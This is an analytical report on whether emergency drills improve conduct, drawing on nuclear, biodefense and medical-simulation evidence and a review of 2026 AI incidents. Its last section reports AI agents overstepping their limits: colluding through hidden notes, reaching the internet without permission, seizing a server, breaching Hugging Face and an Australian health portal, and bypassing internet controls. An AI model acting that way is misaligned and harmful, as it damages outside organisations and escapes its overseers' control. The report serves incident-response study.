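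The drill score may no longer distinguish between plants. NRC staff reported in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that every indicator worse than green from 2015 to 2024 involved sudden changes in a reactor's operation. This implies that no plant's drill score fell below 90% in those ten years. The plants may all be well prepared, or may all have learned to keep their scores from falling below that threshold. When the regulator checked the indicator against data from 70 plants in the 1990s, the indicator did mostly identify those with deteriorating emergency preparedness.

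Outside checks matter more when everyone scores well. But the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that in March 2026 the Commission approved the staff's plan to inspect drill evaluations every two years instead of every year. Staff argued that inspectors hadn't found significant problems in this area. After the current three-year cycle, plants will also run their own mock attacks while the regulator observes, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

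An AI company could copy the narrow tasks and the rule against removing failures. The nuclear score is based on about 60 opportunities a year at a typical one-reactor plant, and the company could get more data than that by running ten-minute drills for each shift. But people who don't report to the chief executive should do some of the scoring.

### Whether anyone carries out the fixes

*Biodefense* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that key US agencies held 74 joint exercises on biological threats from 2009 to 2019 but didn't routinely work together to look for patterns in the results. Without a joint review, if three exercises expose a shortage of the same equipment, each shortage may be reported as a local problem.

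The auditors also examined 19 after-action reports, 11 from exercises and the rest from real outbreaks. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the auditors found a "disconnect" between the exercises and what the COVID-19 response required. If the agencies had rehearsed the wrong problems, better follow-up wouldn't have been enough.

Neither finding gives the share of exercise fixes that agencies completed. The nearest figure is in GAO's *Actions Needed to Address Long Standing Challenges* (2023), which reported that 21 of GAO's 29 recommendations on biological threats had still not been carried out in March 2023. These were an auditor's recommendations, and some were probably recent and expensive, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often a company completes simple fixes, such as correcting its own phone list. It shows that accepting advice is much easier than acting on it, since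 agencies had generally agreed with the 16 recommendations GAO made in 2021.

Nuclear plants have formal programmes for correcting problems and inspectors permanently on site. NRC staff still counted 972 findings in ten years under the procedure that checks how plants identify and correct problems, more than under any other. Only 12 were serious enough to rate as white, the second-lowest of four severity levels. The total partly reflects how broad the procedure is, but it suggests that a company without outside inspectors shouldn't assume its fixes are getting done.

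The NRC considered scoring plants on whether they completed corrective actions on time, but rejected the idea because each plant defined "on time" differently. A single company can avoid this problem by using one definition. The company should count a fix as finished only when the fix passes its test, since a manager could otherwise meet the deadline just by emailing out a new rule.

### Who should see the results

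The players should see the full score first, because they can correct mistakes in it. Whoever is responsible for a fix needs enough detail to carry it out. The observers should report bypasses and overdue fixes directly to the board. In the example, the chief executive's message led to a bypass, and he might ask for a gentler version if the report went through him.

Report writers usually soften a finding by rewording it. For example, "The relief engineer reopened the gateway on the chief executive's order, without the second signature" becomes "Staff would benefit from greater clarity about restart authority." The new sentence embarrasses nobody, but it misdiagnoses the failure, so the company would train an engineer who already knew the rule and leave the restart software unfinished.

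Company lawyers have a more serious reason to be careful, because a regulator or an injured customer could use the report to show that the company knew about a weakness that later caused harm. The danger is greatest when the company never fixed the weakness, so fixing it is the best protection. Lawyers can advise on who receives the report, but they shouldn't change the scores, and the observers should keep their original notes. Having a lawyer commission the report may help keep it out of court, but this isn't worth doing if it prevents the engineers from reading it.

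Outsiders don't need a list of unfixed weaknesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps the results of its security indicator secret to avoid helping attackers. An AI company could publish the dates of its exercises, the number of bypasses and the share of fixes finished on time. But publishing the number of bypasses would give managers a reason to hold easier exercises, so an outside observer should also confirm that the exercises were hard enough for teams to fail.

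The company also has to make it safe to admit a bypass. Morgan Lewis reported that early in 2026 the nuclear regulator decided to stop counting white findings that a plant identifies itself towards the ratings that trigger extra oversight. Inspectors still check that the plant has dealt with them. An AI company could likewise promise that a bypass someone reports voluntarily won't affect that person's bonus, while still requiring a fix by a set date.

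## Evidence that rehearsal changes what people do under pressure

Doctors and nurses who practise on simulators treat real patients better, and operating teams in a simulated crisis miss far fewer steps when they have a checklist. The evidence for emergency exercises is weaker, because researchers have rarely followed participants into a real emergency. It is weakest for senior decision-makers, such as the executives who can waive a safeguard at an AI company.

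### From confidence to conduct

Studies of exercises mostly measure one of four things. The table lists them from the weakest evidence of changed conduct to the strongest.

| Finding | What it can show | What might still be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants feel better prepared | They found the exercise worthwhile | They would act exactly as before |
| The exercise exposes faults in a plan | The plan had those faults | Nobody fixes them, or people ignore the plan |
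| Participants do better in a later simulation | They can carry out the steps | They act differently when the harm is real |
| Participants do better in a real emergency | Rehearsal may have changed their conduct | They were more careful people to begin with |

Education researchers often use a similar scale, the Kirkpatrick model, whose four levels, from lowest to highest, are reactions, learning, behaviour and results. "Behaviour" means what people do at work after the training. "Results" can include changes to an organisation, so an exercise can reach the top level if a hospital improves its plans afterwards, even if the hospital hasn't faced an emergency.

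High confidence ratings after an exercise are weak evidence that it prepared people, because most participants will say it did when the hosts have gone to the trouble of organising it. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, for example, describes a tabletop after which more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a health emergency.

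Comparing people before and after an exercise gives slightly better evidence. In *Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation*, 78 people at an Indian teaching hospital, a third of them administrators, scored higher on a questionnaire after the training. They had also attended lectures, which alone could explain the rise.

### What the reviews found

Skryabina and colleagues (2017), in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, reviewed 86 studies, about three-quarters of them from the United States. Participants knew more about emergency procedures and felt more confident after the exercises. Organisations most often benefited by finding gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at long-term effects on people's work or at real emergencies, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the gains lasted.

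Beerens and Tehler (2016) found in *Scoping the field of disaster exercise evaluation* that researchers often use exercises to study something else and seldom study exercise evaluation itself. Large emergencies are also too rare for much statistical testing. According to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 but had little systematic data for comparing programmes.

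Newer reviews haven't changed this much. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 studies of tabletops for ambulance crews and others who handle mass casualties before they reach hospital. Ten studies measured reactions, ten measured learning, and eight scored how well people performed during the exercise itself. Only one randomly assigned its participants. It tested 83 paramedic students and followed up just a week later.

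Two of the 13 studies measured behaviour after the exercise. In one, doctors who had taken a disaster course went on to jobs such as preparedness coordinator or trainee instructor. This is a good result for the course, but it doesn't show how they act under pressure. The other study, of a bombing in Manchester, was the only one of the 13 that followed participants into a real emergency.

Many evaluations also come from people with an interest in a favorable result, though their conclusions may well be right. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, reviewed 15 studies, ten of which described a single exercise. In at least six, the people who developed the exercise also drew the lessons from it. Only six of the 15 studies met more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. However, Chambers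 and colleagues were looking for advice on designing exercises, so not all of the studies were designed to show that exercises work.

Larger exercises don't seem to have attracted much more research. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* included 20 studies from 2001 to 2021, or about one a year worldwide.

Among the groups studied, the strategic crisis teams that run Dutch hospitals in a disaster are probably the closest match to an AI company's leaders. In *Disaster Exercises to Prepare Hospitals for Mass-Casualty Incidents*, Verheul, Dückers and colleagues (2018) compared evaluation reports from exercises at two times and could not establish that team members learned from taking part. Between a hospital's first report and its last, the number of suggested improvements rose in six categories, fell in six and stayed the same in two.

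If the teams were learning, their lists of suggested improvements should have become shorter. But a longer list could also mean that the second exercise was harder or that the evaluators had become more observant. Of the 32 reports, 81% described the objectives of the exercise, yet only 30% of the suggested improvements related to those objectives. The study is therefore better evidence that the hospitals evaluated their exercises badly than that their leaders learned nothing. A company with similar reports couldn't tell whether its teams had failed to learn or its exercises had been badly evaluated.

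### The Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment. Two months earlier, local health services had held two exercises on mass casualties. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop for 108 people, mostly commanders. A week later, Exercise Socrates simulated a suicide bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport in real time, with 187 invented casualties. Both exercises used a new, still unfinished plan for distributing casualties among hospitals.

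*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 86 health staff who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017, 79 of them in Manchester. It compared 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise with 50 who hadn't. Those who had taken part felt that their training had prepared them better, but they didn't rate their own response, or their organisation's coordination and communication, significantly higher than the others did.

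In each group, 79% said they had followed the emergency plan, which is close to what an AI company would want to know about its own procedure. The exercises appear to have made no difference. With only 66 answers, though, the true gap between the groups could be about 20 percentage points in either direction, so rehearsal may have improved adherence by an amount too small for the survey to detect.

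In the previous three years, 46% of the comparison group had also practised their organisation's plan, compared with 89% of the exercised staff. The two groups worked side by side on the night, and one participant remembered colleagues being glad to have someone there who knew what to do. If exercised staff guided the others, comparing individuals would understate how useful the exercises were. Comparing whole hospitals would capture that help, but hospitals that exercise more are probably better run in other ways.

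The researchers also interviewed 21 of the Manchester staff, who gave more specific examples. The exercises had shown that hospitals could cope with the number of casualties in the new plan, so leaders felt confident using the plan on the night, although it was unfinished. One responder had learned in an exercise to keep operating-theatre space free for head injuries, and did so. Other staff kept injured parents and children together, which nobody had considered before.

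These examples are believable because people described particular decisions and where the ideas for them came from. They also complicate the case for using rehearsal to make people follow rules, because staff who understood the system's limits were more willing to change their usual practice during the emergency.

Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response, which is too strong a claim for a study that relied on the memories of people who chose to respond. Three of the five authors also worked in Public Health England's Emergency Response Department when the exercises took place, though not on the teams that ran them. A more objective study might have used ambulance records to compare how quickly exercised and unexercised teams moved patients.

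The tabletop exercise, Elsa, appears to have helped a smaller share of respondents than the real-time exercise, Socrates. Of the 13 respondents who had attended Elsa, 5 said it made a difference to their response, compared with 24 of the 28 who had attended Socrates. This isn't a fair comparison of the two formats, because eight people attended both and commanders may have needed different things from clinical staff. The results are still a reason to follow a tabletop with a real-time exercise.

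Recreating time pressure needn't be expensive. Socrates used the Emergo Train System, a simulation method that does so without the cost and disruption of a live drill. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, a summary of Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), reports that simple simulations of this kind can produce many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises. An AI company could run an exercise in real time with printed alerts and a phone, and save the test system for its drills.

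Several Manchester staff thought it mattered that the exercises were recent, and one wondered whether the response would have gone as well six months after the training. The study doesn't show whether it would have, because everyone's emergency came about two months after their exercise. A company that holds one exercise a year would be within two months of its last exercise for only a sixth of the year.

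### What a checklist does without practice

A written aid can change what people do even if they never rehearse with it. Arriaga and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, put 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals through 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team used checklists in half of its crises, chosen at random, and worked from memory in the other half.

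The teams missed 6% of critical steps with a checklist and 23% without one. Every team did better with a checklist. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for tiredness and for what the teams had learned from earlier crises in the series.

Each team worked both with and without the checklists, so differences in skill between teams couldn't distort the comparison. Teams also had roughly the same experience in both conditions, so the trial tested the effect of the checklists rather than of practice. On its own, it gives hospitals a reason to print checklists but not to rehearse, though people sometimes cite results like these in favour of drills.

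The effects of practice and written instructions can also be hard to separate in real life. In Manchester, one member of staff panicked for the first couple of minutes, found an action card with instructions for the role, and then "fell into training mode". The card might have been enough for someone who had never practised, or it may have worked because it reminded this person of what they had done two months before.

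If an AI company introduces a card and an exercise in the same month, it won't know which one helped. It should probably introduce the card first, because the card costs almost nothing and has better evidence behind it. In the invented Friday evening scenario, the engineer would need only a few lines from the emergency procedure. The company could then run an exercise to see whether anyone remembers to pick up the card.

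The trial used simulated crises, so it doesn't show how many real patients the checklists would save. Writing a checklist also requires knowing the right steps in advance, which is easier for a cardiac arrest than for an AI agent doing something no one has seen before.

### From the simulator to the patient

The largest body of evidence on the effect of practice itself comes from medical simulators, which range from plastic models to computerised mannequins. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) combined 609 studies of more than 35,000 trainees. It compared simulator training with no such training and measured the difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's results normally vary.

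| What the studies measured | Studies | Effect in all studies | Effect in randomised trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | 118 | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| Time taken on a simulator | 210 | 1.14 | 0.75 |
| Technique on a simulator | 426 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Time taken with real patients | 20 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Other conduct with real patients | 50 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Effects on patients, such as complications | 32 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

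If results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means that the average trained person does better than about 69% of untrained people, and an effect of 1.0 means about 84%. Two-thirds of the studies had no comparison group and tested the same people before and after training. This tends to overstate the effect of training, because people also learn from their ordinary work between the tests, so the randomised trials are better evidence.

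In those trials, training improved conduct with real patients (0.85) almost as much as it improved technique on a simulator (0.98). The main drop in benefit was between staff conduct and patient outcomes, which makes sense because a patient's recovery depends on many things besides one doctor's skill. The medical evidence that practice changes conduct is therefore more encouraging than the figure for patients suggests.

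A later meta-analysis, *Technology enhanced simulation for healthcare professionals*, supports the general result. It combined 59 randomised trials published between 2011 and 2021 and found an effect of 0.80 relative to traditional teaching, a stricter comparison than no training. The figure mixes different kinds of outcome, so it doesn't replace the separate estimate for patients.

But most of this research concerns specific skills. The most common subject in Cook and colleagues' meta-analysis was keyhole surgery, and only 33 of the 609 studies dealt with communication and teamwork. Researchers also usually tested technique on the same simulator that trainees had practised on, and used a different one for only 14% of those measurements.

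Skills may fade with time or fail to carry over even to a fairly similar task. Seven of the 426 studies of technique found that people did worse after training. In two of them, trainees practised one procedure and were tested on another, such as removing an appendix after learning to remove a gallbladder. In two more, the test came three months or two years after the training. Cook and colleagues offered these only as possible explanations, and seven results out of 426 prove little. They still give a company reason to doubt that rehearsing the theft of a model in January will prepare its staff for a different emergency in November.

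Evidence is mixed for the usual explanation of why simulators work, which is that trainees can repeat a task and find out at once what they did wrong. Studies with more feedback often found smaller effects, contrary to what Cook and colleagues had expected, although they cautioned that other differences between the studies could be responsible. Training spread over more than one day had somewhat larger effects, but these differences were rarely statistically significant. This weakly supports holding several short sessions instead of one long one, and short sessions are also easier to schedule.

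### What carries over to an AI company

The medical trials are a reasonable guide to how practice affects an engineer's emergency shutdown of a model, because the tasks are similar. The engineer cuts the model's tool access in much the same way whether it is copying passwords or attacking another company, so a new cause matters little. She can practise every month and check the system's records within minutes to see whether the shutdown worked. Practice should make her faster and less likely to leave out a step.

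Responding to an executive's request to waive a review is harder to practise than handling a surgical or airline emergency. Surgical teams and airline crews can repeat a known emergency in a simulator until everyone gets it right, but each request to waive a review comes with a different argument. A head of safety who refuses may never learn whether he was right, because nobody can observe the harm that the model would have caused if released. A facilitator can tell him whether he applied the procedure correctly, but not whether the refusal was wise. He also might not face a real request for years.

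Surgeons also rarely have anything to gain from leaving out a step. When a team in the checklist trial missed one, someone had probably forgotten it or run out of time. An executive may remember a safety review but want to skip it because a launch, a bonus or a reputation depends on doing so. Evidence that checklists prevent forgetting is of limited use when someone has decided not to follow one. In the invented exercise, the relief engineer knew he needed a second signature and reopened the gateway without it.

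A written procedure could plausibly still help the person on the other side of that conversation, as the invented company's standard reply was meant to help its relief engineer. The surgical trial didn't test this. Everyone in an operating room normally wants the patient to survive, so nobody had to use the checklist to resist an order.

Manchester is the best argument against being too pessimistic about rehearsal. Few of its commanders had ever dealt with an attack on that scale, but they recognised each other and knew who did what, which they had learned in a way that didn't depend on the details of the scenario. An AI company's staff could gain the same from almost any realistic exercise. But the Manchester exercise also closely resembled the real event, with a suicide bombing in the same city and, as one participant recalled, similar numbers of casualties. A company planning for AI systems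 that don't yet exist can't count on predicting an emergency so closely.

Rehearsal could do some harm if it raises confidence without improving conduct. The exercised staff in Manchester felt better prepared but didn't rate their performance higher than other staff rated theirs, and the same pattern could be dangerous in a less careful group. A chief executive who has done well in two gentle tabletops may feel entitled to trust his instincts in a real emergency. None of the studies above shows this happening, but it would look like a success in a survey of confidence.

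### Measuring improvised overrides

None of the trials and surveys described here measured improvised overrides directly. The checklist trial counted missed steps, and the Manchester survey asked people whether they had followed the plan. Neither measure is a good substitute, because a dangerous restart without a second signature could count as only one missed step, and an executive who ordered one might still say he had followed the plan.

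The medical reviews also can't establish how well corporate exercises work. Prashanth and colleagues, for example, excluded corporate and cybersecurity tabletops unless they involved a medical response. A trial useful to an AI company would have to give rehearsed and unrehearsed staff the same written procedure and then tempt them to break it.

A company could run a small trial of this kind on its own engineers. Suppose it has 40 engineers on its night rota and plans to train all of them during the year. In January, it gives all 40 the same card and picks 20 at random to rehearse. It trains the other 20 in July. In April, every engineer gets a surprise call and has to stop a group of agents on a test system. A real manager then phones and asks for an immediate restart without the second signature. Observers who don't know which engineers have rehearsed record what each one does.

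If ten of the untrained engineers restarted the system and only three of the trained ones did, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p = 0.04). Because everyone had the same card, the company could attribute the difference to practice. It would need to finish all the calls within a few days, before the engineers could warn each other. It should also tell them months ahead, in general terms, that unannounced tests will happen.

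Executives are harder to study because each company has only one chief executive. Several companies could agree to rehearse the same scenario, draw lots to decide whose leaders go first, and have outside observers score them all. Even with ten companies, the trial would be small, and the leaders would know that no real launch was at risk.

Real incidents would eventually provide better evidence if reviewers recorded which staff had rehearsed and how long before, whether they had a written procedure in front of them, and whether each override followed it. A single company would need many years to collect enough cases. Companies could collect them sooner by pooling their records, though those with more embarrassing overrides would have less reason to contribute.

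## How AI companies handled the emergencies of 2026

OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and up to eight weeks to learn that another agent had got into an Australian government health portal. A tabletop exercise would have done little to shorten either delay, because people can't make decisions about a break-in they don't know of. Other delays came from choices, which staff can rehearse in an exercise. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into a suspicious test and let it continue. In August, the company knew about the Australian breach but waited another four weeks to tell the government.

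A detection delay lasts from the start of a problem until someone notices that something is wrong. A decision delay lasts from then until someone acts. A notification delay lasts from when a company knows that an outsider is affected until it tells them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

About 700 OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI described its staff's response in a technical report that August. Times in the table are in UTC.

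| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An agent was leaving notes for other agents and reaching the internet without permission | Not public |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | A shared software server had failed, and agents turned out to have administrator control of it | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and told the server's developer the next day |
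| 7 July | Nothing new | Restarted the cyber tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert at 12.03 about unusual account activity | Began stopping test runs at 17.37 |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials were among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face, discovered the connection and blocked the test |
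| 21 July | Nothing new | Told the public |
| 25 July | Nothing new | Stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Another version from the same model family was still in use | Shut it down |

The 27 June alert is the closest real parallel to the invented Friday call. Responders worked out that agents were using the server to exchange notes and as a route through the network, but the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. A hacking test is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking, so staff who trace an alert to one can feel they have fully explained it. OpenAI didn't explain in its report what the staff considered, whether they followed a written threshold, or how many similar alerts had proved harmless. Stopping the test would probably have caused little disruption, since no customers depended on it.

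According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response also weren't aware of the agents' message board, or its significance, on 5 and 6 July, although responders had identified it more than a week earlier. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator can look for this kind of communication gap by asking each player whom they would tell about the alert, then asking those people what they would do with the news.

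Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible came from later runs and used a different weakness in the server. The restart on 7 July may therefore have mattered more. Engineers had closed the weaknesses they knew about, so they had some reason to think the tests were safe, but agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July. It isn't public who approved the restart or what evidence they asked for. The sample procedure described earlier would have required two signatures to restart a stopped system.

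On 19 July, responders took five hours and 34 minutes after the alert to stop anything. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. The alert came at 5.03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, and responders had to work out what it meant before they could choose what to stop. They may also have lacked a good way to stop tests, because OpenAI is only now developing a tool that can halt them by type across the whole company. A drill could have exposed such a gap.

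OpenAI has since adopted a rule that its safety, security and research teams should pause an activity if they can't show conclusively, within 30 minutes of a page, that the alert is false. If this rule had been in force on 19 July, and someone had been awake to apply it, the runs would have stopped by about 12.35, some two hours before the agents read the secrets.

OpenAI then widened its response in steps, from stopping one test to stopping a family of models. Starting with a narrow stop was reasonable, since OpenAI also cut off internet access from the research environment. But staff had reported on 23 July that everything using those models was shut down, and they took six more days to find the version they had missed. This is better evidence that stops can fail than the unnamed start-up's "kill switch" in Tom's Hardware.

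### Which plan, and whose account

OpenAI had separate plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents before the intrusion. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July, but it isn't public whether anyone invoked the AI safety plan then or earlier. OpenAI has since acknowledged that agents can behave in ways that don't fit neatly into either category. It is adding rules to the safety plan about which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

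If those rules are new, people probably had to settle some questions of authority during the emergency. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company later moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in its first "security sprint". Altman recalled learning how serious the incident was from a security employee, who wrote that he had seen nothing like it in his career.

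OpenAI hasn't disclosed any emergency waiver. The agents' reduced safeguards were a normal part of such tests.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but METR didn't examine OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes. Both were outside the agreed scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the period under review ran from 7 to 13 July, after staff had let the June run continue. METR says the period officially began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later.

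Outside experts have judged OpenAI more harshly than it judged itself. Jake Williams, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called it "nothing short of negligence" that the security team knew agents were exploiting the server and didn't add enough monitoring. IANS also quotes OpenAI as admitting that early signals "should have triggered" a faster response. But OpenAI wrote "could have" in its published text, conceding that staff had a chance to act sooner but not that they were at fault.

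The difference may matter in court. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI, alleging that it ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety measures, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. Altman rejects the state's description of events. The case could eventually make public the internal messages that would show who decided what on 27 June and 7 July.

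### Hugging Face's own response

Hugging Face detected the intrusion sooner than OpenAI did, as one would expect of the company under attack. The intruding agents spent the weekend moving through Hugging Face's systems. Their last action came at 14.14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the company's security team had cut their network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The company listed better alerting among its fixes, so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends, so holding every exercise on a weekday afternoon would be a mistake.

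Hugging Face told the public about the attack three days after it ended, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company said it didn't yet know which model was behind the attack or whether any customer data was affected. It had also reported the incident to the police.

Hugging Face's investigators had much the same problem as the invented company's team at 23.35. They wanted an AI model to analyse the attackers' commands, but the filters on the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face could not waive another company's filter. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

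This was a sensible improvisation, and Hugging Face now advises others to choose and check such a model before they need one. It hasn't disclosed whether it was following a written emergency procedure, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone waived any of the company's safeguards. Planners could give their players the same problem and see whether anyone knows which model to use.

### The Australian Medicare portal

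An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance scheme, and read files that weren't public. Most of the dates below come from government emails and text messages released in November and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The dates are in Australian time, so the breach falls on 19 June, which was still 18 June in the United States.

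| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent got into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, which it had found while reviewing old runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 | OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 14.12 | Services Australia staff saw the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed the weakness, informed Australia's digital intelligence agency and took the portal offline |
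| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learned of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public |

The breach went undetected for at most 54 days. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted the company to search billions of old runs. Services Australia hadn't noticed the breach, and Albanese wants to know why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

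The notification delay was deliberate and lasted at least 29 days. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He called the response "not good enough" and said the company had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

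The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records, and the Australian government called the impact relatively minor. But the portal stayed online with the same weakness for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach, and an attacker could have found it too.

It isn't public who at OpenAI decided to wait, or whether anyone invoked the AI safety plan. The plan may not have helped much. As OpenAI summarised it in May, staff investigate, decide whether an incident is reportable and then gather information from the investigation for the authorities, within any legal deadline. Australia had no mandatory reporting rule for AI incidents, so there may have been no deadline. A team that had rehearsed this sequence perfectly might still have waited for more facts. The first fix should therefore be to the procedure, requiring staff to send a short notice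 within, say, 24 hours of finding that a model has entered someone else's system.

Staff can then rehearse sending it. The facilitator might tell the lawyer on duty that a model read files on a foreign government's server two months ago, and that nobody yet knows whether the files included personal data. The lawyer must decide what to write, whom to send it to and how to confirm that someone has read it. OpenAI's email went unread for about 36 hours, and a weekend passed before the agency began checking whether the weakness was real. A phone call to a named security officer might have saved several days.

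The Australian side could use the practice too. The agency's staff rated the breach as low impact, and they and their minister's office took nine days after the email arrived to inform the prime minister's office. The AI Safety Institute found out that same day, after one of the minister's advisers had asked whether anyone had contacted it. Meanwhile, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Officials understandably wanted to be ready for questions, but an exercise could show them how easily preparing an announcement can delay a warning to others.

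OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, which looks much better. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and OpenAI's responders contacted it for help revoking stolen credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that they learned through this contact that their own agents were responsible. In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI needed nothing from the other side, and nobody there was asking questions. Notification exercises should resemble the Medicare case, because it is easier to keep putting off a call that nobody expects.

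It is unclear how many other incidents OpenAI has yet to make public. SGGP reported that, according to California's lawsuit, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, and had made 27 of them public. OpenAI may still have told the affected organisations about the others. Information Age reported that by the October hearing, the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

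### Anthropic's halt and OpenAI's pauses

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during wrongly configured evaluations, the earliest in April. It had halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure about Hugging Face. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests, though it could be a coincidence. Anthropic announced the breaches a week after the halt, which is fairly quick. The gap between April and 23 July matters more, but it is unclear from the dates alone whether staff failed to notice the breaches or noticed them and carried on. In October, Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, Information Age reported.

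OpenAI's training pauses in August were a different kind of decision from the stops on 19 July, because its leaders had weeks to consider them, the attack was over and the public was watching. The pauses show that the company was willing to give up training time while it improved security, but they are little evidence of whether an engineer on night duty could have ordered a stop.

The September pause came closer to an emergency. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet controls, and the company stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) presents this incident as the trigger, but the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites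 over the summer. OpenAI took at most five days to announce the wider pause if the 20 September incident was the trigger, but far longer if it was responding to the summer's incidents.

### Whether drills would have helped

The table sorts the main delays by what might have shortened them.

| Delay | What happened | Length | What might have shortened it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | 9 days | Better monitoring of agents |
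| Detection | OpenAI found the Medicare breach | Up to 54 days | Better monitoring, or an earlier review of old runs |
| Decision | On-call staff let the June run continue | 8 days until the server went offline | A written threshold for stopping, practised by the staff on duty |
| Decision | Responders began stopping runs on 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes | A time limit on doubt, and a switch tested in drills |
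| Notification | OpenAI told Services Australia | At least 29 days | A rule requiring partial notice, practised by the lawyers on duty |
| Notification | Word reached the Australian prime minister's office | 9 days | An up-to-date contact list, tested by phone |

OpenAI had dropped its promise of yearly drills in 2025, but the evidence doesn't show that this caused the delays. OpenAI may have held exercises anyway, and no otherwise similar company kept drilling, had the same incident and reacted faster. Anthropic removed its own commitment about two months before its earliest known breach, but that timing doesn't establish a causal link either. A drill planned early in 2026 might also have covered a more familiar emergency, such as the theft of a model, and left the on-call staff no better prepared for agents that leave each other notes.

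Better monitoring might have done more for Hugging Face than any exercise. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current system, which reads the agents' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Someone would still have had to act on the alert. On 27 June, responders received an alert, traced it to the right test and left the test running. More alerts will help only if the people who get them are ready to stop something on incomplete evidence.

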